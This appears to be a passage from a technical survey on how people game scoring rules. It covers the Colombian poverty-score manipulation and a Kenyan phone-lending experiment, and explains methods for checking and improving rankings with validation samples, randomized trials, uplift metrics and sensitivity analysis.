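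A real bank may not know how hard it is for people to game its rule. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the decision maker learns by watching how people respond to a series of rules. The paper compares its performance with that of the best single rule, taking into account how people would have responded to that rule. Timing can also matter. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model in which people take time to adapt, and the decision maker can steer the game towards either of two equilibria by acting proactively or reactively.

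### How Colombian officials moved families below the cutoff

Colombia built one of the largest poverty rankings in the developing world in the 1990s. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp jump in the number of people appeared exactly at the cutoff after local officials received the formula.

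Camacho and Conover used records of about 18 million people, collected between 1994 and 2003. The central government explained the formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997, and the jump appeared in 1998 and grew. In separate household surveys, where nobody had a reason to cheat, the distribution of scores stayed smooth. Before the government explained the formula, some mayors had instead arranged more interviews around elections, when many voters believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

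Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so officials or their staff had probably changed the answers rather than the final score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey.

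In this case, it was largely politicians who could game the ranking, and a family's chance of benefiting depended on where it lived. When a municipality's elections became more competitive by one standard deviation, the jump at the cutoff grew by 0.18 standard deviations. The jump also appeared to be smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers. Two equally poor families in different towns could therefore end up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

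The jump shows that many scores were false, but it doesn't identify every false score or show how poor those families were. Many of the flagged scores lay between 35 and 47, so a programme with a cutoff of 30 would have admitted far fewer of these people, at least until officials adjusted to the new cutoff. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

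### Scoring rules that allow for gaming in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use data from people's phones to decide who gets a loan. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. In some weeks the app paid participants for one randomly chosen action, such as each text they sent, while in other weeks they had no reason to change their behaviour. Comparing these weeks showed how easily people could change that action.

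Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. Each cent of reward increased the number of texts sent 49 times as much as it increased the number of people called during the working day. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th. Actions that were easier to change on average also varied more between people in how much they changed, so they distorted the scores more.

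The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. The standard rule used the behaviours that predicted best in ordinary weeks. The robust rule was the one predicted to work best after people had responded to it. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text a person sent, and the robust rule deducted 0.11 cents. Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. A lottery decided which rule applied to each person and whether they saw the formula.

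| Average error across all characteristics | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The errors are root mean squared differences between what the app paid people and what it should have paid. Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%, while switching to a published robust rule raised the error by 9.3%. The difference between the two published rules was statistically significant across all characteristics but not for income alone.

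Even without gaming, the phone data predicted income and intelligence only weakly. Payments rose smoothly with the score, and nobody competed for a limited number of places. The experiment is therefore good evidence that allowing for gaming reduces errors in the size of payments, but less direct evidence that it improves the ranking.

A lender may not need months of data on each person to use this method. In their online appendix of August 2026, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight repeated the cost estimates with only one observation per person, averaged over many random draws, and got almost the same results. They also replaced the measured costs with guesses from a survey. In simulations, using the guesses gave about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income but none for intelligence.

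### Secrecy, lotteries and other remedies

Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well in Kenya over a few weeks. Participants who did not see it often guessed wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that lowered their pay. But secret formulas leak, and some people learn them before others. Björkegren and colleagues describe a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula over several months, then took $30,000 in one day. If everyone could game a public formula equally but only insiders can game a secret one, the secret formula can produce a worse order. Secrecy also denies people an explanation of decisions about them, and European law requires some form of explanation.

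Randomness makes gaming less attractive without hiding the rule. *Manipulative Consumers* (Richter and Roketskiy, 2023) describes a result by the economist Ian Ball in which an intermediary randomises the data, so people cannot tell exactly what to aim for. This should deter people who dislike risk, but it may not deter those who care only about their average reward. Björkegren and colleagues object that people should be able to know how an organisation evaluates them.

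Lotteries also give places to the wrong people. Suppose true quantity and gaming ability are normal, unrelated and equally variable, and the stakes are 1. Ranking then achieves 71% of the best possible gain over random selection. If a coin toss decides between ranking and a lottery, the stakes halve and the correlation between score and true quantity rises to 0.89, but the average gain falls to half of 89%, or about 45%, of the best possible. In this example, the main benefit of the lottery is that people waste less effort on gaming. Random allocation can improve accuracy in other settings, according to work by Braverman and Garg that Frankel and Kartik cite.

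Features that are hard to fake are a better basis for a ranking, provided they still predict the true quantity. But dropping the easy ones can discard useful information, and in simulations with the Kenyan data it sometimes made predictions worse. The robust rule instead kept some of them at a lower weight. A feature that is hard for most applicants to fake but easy for those with rich parents or technical skills can make the order unfair, and may do more harm than one that everybody can fake equally. Features that nobody can change, such as where a person grew up, avoid gaming but give people no way to improve their place.

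Many companies instead retrain their models whenever behaviour changes. Each new model fits people's responses to the previous one, and people then change their behaviour again. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, chosen to show how badly this can go, retraining alternated indefinitely between two kinds of rule. Every rule looked accurate on the latest data and failed once people saw it. With the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then performed worse. The approach is especially risky for lenders and welfare agencies, which may wait years to find out that a model has failed.

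Replacing the proxy altogether gives an organisation some time before people learn to game the new one, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Colombia introduced a second version of its poverty census, and Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating that one too.

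## Checking a ranking without seeing the true outcome

A model can predict its proxy perfectly and still rank people in the wrong order, so testing it on more of the same records cannot show whether the order is right. Suppose a hospital wants to rank the patients of two clinics, North and South, by their risk of diabetes. Each clinic has 1,000 patients, and the hospital knows only how many have a recorded diagnosis. The two hypothetical scenarios below both fit these records.

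| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | 240 | 200 |
| World 1: share of cases that doctors record | 80% | 50% |
| World 1: patients with diabetes | 300 | 400 |
| World 2: share of cases that doctors record | 80% | 80% |
| World 2: patients with diabetes | 300 | 250 |

Ranking North's patients first is right in World 2 and wrong in World 1. Because the records are identical, a model trained on them gives the same scores in both worlds and has the same measured accuracy.

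Records of untreated people are also not enough to check a ranking by effects. Who gains most can depend on how much the intervention shifts people's inclinations, and the records are the same whether that shift will be small or large.

### Measuring the truth for a few people

A hospital that cannot test every patient for diabetes may be able to test a sample. The simplest check is whether the diabetes rate rises with the score. Suppose the hospital tests 200 patients in each of five score bands and finds diabetes in 4%, 9%, 15%, 31% and 28% of them, from the lowest band to the highest. The score clearly separates the bottom of the list from the top. The 3-point drop in the last band may be due to chance, since its standard error is 4.6 points. Reliably detecting a real drop of that size would take about 3,600 tests in each of those two bands.

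Averages can rise from band to band even if the ranking places one group too low, as ranking by cost did with Black patients, so the hospital also has to compare groups at equal scores. If it tests 300 patients from each clinic, matched on score, and finds diabetes in 24% of North's and 36% of South's, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7. South's patients therefore rank too low, and multiplying their scores by 1.5 would roughly correct this. This check can only find gaps between groups the hospital thinks to compare.

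A simple random sample is wasteful when places are scarce. If a hospital has 100 places for 10,000 patients, a random sample of 500 would include only about five of the patients it selected. The hospital could instead use the same 500 tests on all 100 selected patients, the next 200 on the list, and 200 chosen at random from the other 9,700. Results for patients around the cutoff show whether small changes to the ranking are worth making.

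The 200 tests further down the list are meant to find large mistakes, since a very sick patient who never sees a doctor may have a score near zero. Each test represents 48.5 patients. If four of the tested patients are severely ill, the hospital can expect about 194 such patients in that part of the list, though the true number could be from about 50 to 490. Some patients will refuse the test, and they may be the same people who avoid doctors.

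If the true outcome eventually appears in the records, past outcomes can serve as the validation sample. Wilder and Welle consider an agency that wants to offer help to a given share of the people who would otherwise have a bad outcome. If its risk score is poorly calibrated, the agency may think it is reaching more of them than it is. They suggest applying the allocation rule to people whose outcomes the agency already knows, then making the rule favour high scores more strongly until it reaches the intended share.

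### Testing a ranking with a randomized trial

No blood test can measure an effect, but a trial can measure the average effect in a group. Yadlowsky and colleagues start with the people at the top of the ranking and ask how much more they gain than the average person:

TOC(u) = average effect in the top fraction u − average effect in everyone.

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. Suppose the streaming service randomly phones half of 10,000 subscribers and then sorts all of them by an existing score. Each band in the table contains about 1,000 subscribers who got a call and 1,000 who did not.

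| Score band | Renewed without a call | Renewed with a call | Effect | Average effect down to this band | TOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 50% | 59% | 9 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Next 20% | 60% | 66% | 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Middle 20% | 55% | 62% | 7 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Next 20% | 75% | 77% | 2 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom 20% | 80% | 81% | 1 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, condenses the last column into one number:

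RATE = ∫ α(u)·TOC(u) du,

where the analyst chooses the weights α(u). Equal weights give the area under the TOC curve, or AUTOC, which is about 1.97 points when averaged over the five capacities in the table. Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, here 0.80. The normalized Qini used for earlier examples divides this coefficient by its value for the best possible ranking, which nobody knows in a real trial.

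A score has a RATE of zero if it is unrelated to the effects or if everyone has the same effect, so a RATE near zero is not enough to tell which is true.

These estimates are noisy. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3 for the Qini coefficient and from 0.2 to 7.8 points for the top 20%'s 4-point advantage. Yadlowsky and colleagues prove that recalculating the measure on many random halves of the sample can produce such intervals. In their simulations with 400 people, the Qini coefficient was better at detecting a useful ranking when treatment effects varied across most of the population, and AUTOC was better when the treatment affected only a tenth of people. The model that produces the score must be fitted to data from other people, because a model tested on the same people it was fitted to will seem to rank them better than it does.

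They applied the method to SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, the two blood pressure trials that Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa used to argue for treating patients by expected benefit. They tested five rankings, three based on risk and two on estimated effects, training models on one trial and evaluating them on the other. None of the five had an AUTOC significantly different from zero in either trial. The confidence intervals were wide, so some of the rankings may still be useful. But the result is another reason to doubt the very large average benefit in the high-benefit group, since no ranking reliably identified which patients would benefit more when it was tested on a separate trial.

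### Comparing two rankings at the capacity that matters

Suppose the streaming service sorts the same subscribers by a second score, and the effects are 7, 10, 5, 2 and 1 points from the top band to the bottom.

| Share of subscribers phoned | Average effect, first score | Average effect, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Both scores have a Qini coefficient of 0.80, and the first has the higher AUTOC. The second score is better for a service that can phone 40% of its subscribers, but the service could not learn this from either metric. Yadlowsky and colleagues found a similar conflict in Criteo's advertising data. Ranking by estimated effects had a 25% higher AUTOC for visits than ranking by baseline, but the Qini coefficients were almost equal because the advantage disappeared once the advertiser treated more than the top 10%. Fernández-Loría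 and colleagues recommend comparing rankings on held-out trial data at the share of people the organisation will treat. They also warn that the ranking that looks best in a small pilot may not be the best with more data.

At a given capacity, anyone whom both rankings select, or neither does, contributes equally to both totals. The difference in total benefit is therefore

(sum of effects among people only the first ranking selects) − (sum of effects among people only the second selects).

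Suppose the streaming service can phone 20% of subscribers, and the two scores share 1,200 of their top 2,000. The 2-point difference in the average effect comes entirely from the other 800 in each group, whose effects must differ by 5 points on average. Treating the two top groups as separate samples gives the 2-point difference a standard error of about 3.1. Comparing only the 800 that differ in each group lowers it to about 2.0, because noise from the shared subscribers cancels. Even so, this trial is too small to show which score is better for choosing the top 20%.

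Two rules can agree about most people and still choose quite different groups. In a marketing example from *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a neural network and a simple readable rule agreed on about 76% of customers, with 6.3% targeted by both and 69.6% by neither. The other 24% were targeted by only one of them, nearly four times as many customers as were targeted by both.

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same cancellation helps when the true outcome is unknown for everyone the current rule leaves out. Suppose doctors have enrolled 100 of 10,000 patients, and a new ranking would keep 60 of them and replace the other 40. Staff have assessed the enrolled patients and found that 18 of the 40 who would be replaced have great need. Nobody knows how many of their 40 replacements have great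 need, or how many of the 9,860 patients left out under both rules do.

A decision is correct if it enrols a patient with great need or leaves out a patient without it. If the hospital works out the possible number of correct decisions for each rule separately and then subtracts, the difference could be anywhere from −9,896 to 9,904. But both rules leave out the same 9,860 patients, so those patients cannot affect the difference. Without them, the range is −36 to 44, and the hospital can determine which rule is better by assessing 40 patients.

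An agency can also limit a trial to the people on whom two rankings disagree, so that it does not have to deny help to anyone who qualifies under both. Wilder and Welle describe a related approach, the tie-breaker design, in which an agency holds a lottery only for people close to its cutoff. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) covers programmes that place applicants in several queues, serve the queues in order of priority, and serve people within each queue in order of arrival. The agency randomises which queue an applicant joins, with better odds of a high-priority queue for those in greater need, and otherwise keeps its rules. Comparing applicants assigned to different queues gives ordinary treatment effects if the flow of applicants does not depend on how the queues are moving. Otherwise, it gives effects only for people whose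 queue determined whether they got help.

### Using a small trial to improve an existing score

Trial data can also change the order. In *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, Fernández-Loría and colleagues start from any existing score and a randomized trial that records each person's score, treatment and outcome, with other features optional. They assume that treating one person does not affect another's outcome, and describe three kinds of post-processing:

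- Monotonic post-processing stretches and shifts the scores to match the effects in the trial. It can improve estimates of the effects' size but leaves the order alone.
- Correction post-processing adds or subtracts an amount that depends on a person's features.
- Model-based post-processing uses the score as one more feature in a model of the effects. It can learn any pattern but needs the most data.

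One correction algorithm adjusts the scores of whole groups to improve the ranking directly. Suppose new subscribers respond to calls more strongly than their scores suggest. The algorithm adds the same amount to every new subscriber's score, tries this with different amounts, and keeps the one that most increases the estimated area under the uplift curve. This area differs from the Qini coefficient only by a constant. The algorithm then looks for another group whose scores it can adjust, starting from the corrected scores.

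In simulations where the score was moderately related to the effects, this algorithm gave the best overall results, and in one comparison it needed a sixteenth as much data as other methods. On Criteo's data, however, the results were worse. The researchers ranked users by their predicted chance of visiting the site without ads, then used trials of 10,000 to 250,000 people to try to improve that ranking for the ads' effect on conversions. None of the methods improved the order, and attempts to change it made it worse. When the researchers started from a cruder score, a single recorded feature, the corrections helped once the trial was large enough. An organisation should therefore set aside part of its trial data and adopt a new order only if it ranks people better on that data.

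Arno, Frauen and colleagues (2026) start from effects rather than an existing score. Their method, *Rank-Learner*, uses records of features, treatments and outcomes, which need not come from a trial. It first estimates each person's expected outcome with and without treatment, and their chance of having been treated. It then trains a score g on pairs of people. For persons i and j with estimated effects β̂ᵢ and β̂ⱼ, the model's prediction σ(gᵢ − gⱼ) should match the target

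σ((β̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ)/κ), where σ is the logistic function.

With effects of 6 and 4 points and κ = 2, the target is 0.73, a mild preference for i. With κ = 0.5, it is 0.98. A smaller κ makes the target depend more on who comes first and less on the size of the gap.

Because the estimated effects contain errors, the method adjusts each target using how far the two people's actual outcomes were from the predicted ones. The adjustment matters most for pairs with nearly equal estimated effects, where the order is most doubtful. Arno and colleagues prove that, with this adjustment, small errors in the first step have almost no influence on the result of the second. The method assumes that everyone had some chance of being treated and of not being treated, and that the recorded features include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

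In simulations with 100 people for each step, *Rank-Learner* had an AUTOC of 1.00, compared with 0.88 for the better of two standard effect estimators and 1.40 for a perfect ranking. With 2,000 people for each step, *Rank-Learner* scored 1.37 and the better estimator 1.36. The researchers also trained it on 10,000 Criteo users, selected so that treatment was no longer random, and tested it on up to a million others whose treatment was random. It had the highest average score, but its results over five repetitions overlapped with those of other methods.

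Learning the order directly may not explain all of this advantage. The researchers tuned *Rank-Learner* to rank well on validation data but tuned the effect estimators to predict accurately. Their main comparisons also leave out ranking by baseline, which is often hard to beat on Criteo's data.

### How wrong the assumptions would have to be

An organisation with neither a validation sample nor a trial can still work out how large an error would change its decisions. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, ask how unevenly a record would have to miss or invent cases to explain the whole of a recorded difference between two groups. Their answer extends to reversed orders, provided that sick people are more likely than healthy people to have a positive record. Let c be the recording rate, a the false-positive rate and r the recorded probability.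 If person i has the higher recorded probability but the lower true one, then

c(xᵢ)/c(xⱼ) ≥ r(xᵢ)/r(xⱼ) or a(xᵢ)/a(xⱼ) ≥ r(xᵢ)/r(xⱼ).

North's recorded rate of diabetes is 1.2 times South's. If there are no false entries, ranking North first is wrong only if North's doctors record a share of actual cases at least 1.2 times as large as the share South's doctors record. The hospital only needs to judge whether that ratio is believable, which it can do without knowing either share.

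The same reasoning applies to the whole selected group. Suppose there are no false entries and no two patients' recording rates differ by more than a factor of R. A selected patient certainly belongs in the group if their score is more than R times the cutoff, and an unselected patient certainly does not if their score is less than the cutoff divided by R. Here are the results for an invented list with a cutoff of 0.40 and 100 places.

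| Largest ratio between recording rates | Selected patients who certainly belong | Selected patients in doubt | Unselected patients in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 58 | 42 | 73 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 70 | 238 |
| 2 | 12 | 88 | 700 |

If the hospital believes the ratio is at most 1.2, it has 115 doubtful patients and could test them all. If the ratio could be 2, the records justify only 12 of its 100 choices.

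An analyst can check a ranking by baseline by calculating how much the shifts would have to differ to reverse the order. In the earlier example, two people have baselines of 20% and 10%, and a common shift of 0.5 in log-odds raises their chances by 9.2 and 5.5 points. The second person would need a shift above 0.76, about 50% larger, to gain more than the first. For people with baselines of 44% and 40%, a shift less than 1% larger for the second person would reverse the order, but ranking them wrongly would lose almost no benefit because their effects differ by less than 0.1 points. A useful analysis therefore reports both how easily an order could change and how much benefit would be lost.

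Comparing several proxies for the same hidden state can sometimes show how often each one is wrong. One way to do this is the Hui–Walter method, which Guerdan and colleagues mention in their work on proxy labels. Suppose two yes-or-no records of whether people are sick are available in two populations. The six unknowns are the true share of sick people in each population and the false-positive and false-negative rates of each record. Each population supplies three known shares, which are the people marked sick by both records, by only the first, and by only the second. Together, these six shares are enough to solve for the unknowns if the true share of sick people differs between the populations.

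The solution assumes that each record has the same error rates in both populations and that the two records' errors are unrelated among people with the same true state. Patients who avoid doctors break the second assumption because they have neither a diagnosis code nor a prescription. If North and South record cases at different rates, the first assumption fails too, so the method cannot detect the problem in the two-clinic example.

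### What an argument about the setting can replace

Often, only knowledge of the setting can supply the limits that a sensitivity analysis needs. A doctor who has worked at both clinics may know that they use the same screening programme, so their recording rates are unlikely to differ much. An advertiser may be sure that no ad could raise anyone's chance of buying by 20 points. If the ad shifts everyone equally, that limit is enough to justify ranking rare buyers from the highest baseline down. Reasoning about which traits drive two effects can also make a surrogate more or less credible.

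Such arguments can replace a measurement when the conclusion holds throughout the plausible range, but they cannot narrow that range by themselves. They are weakest on comparisons nobody thought to make. For example, sicker patients generally cost more, but in the 2019 study, Black and white patients with equal costs were not equally sick.
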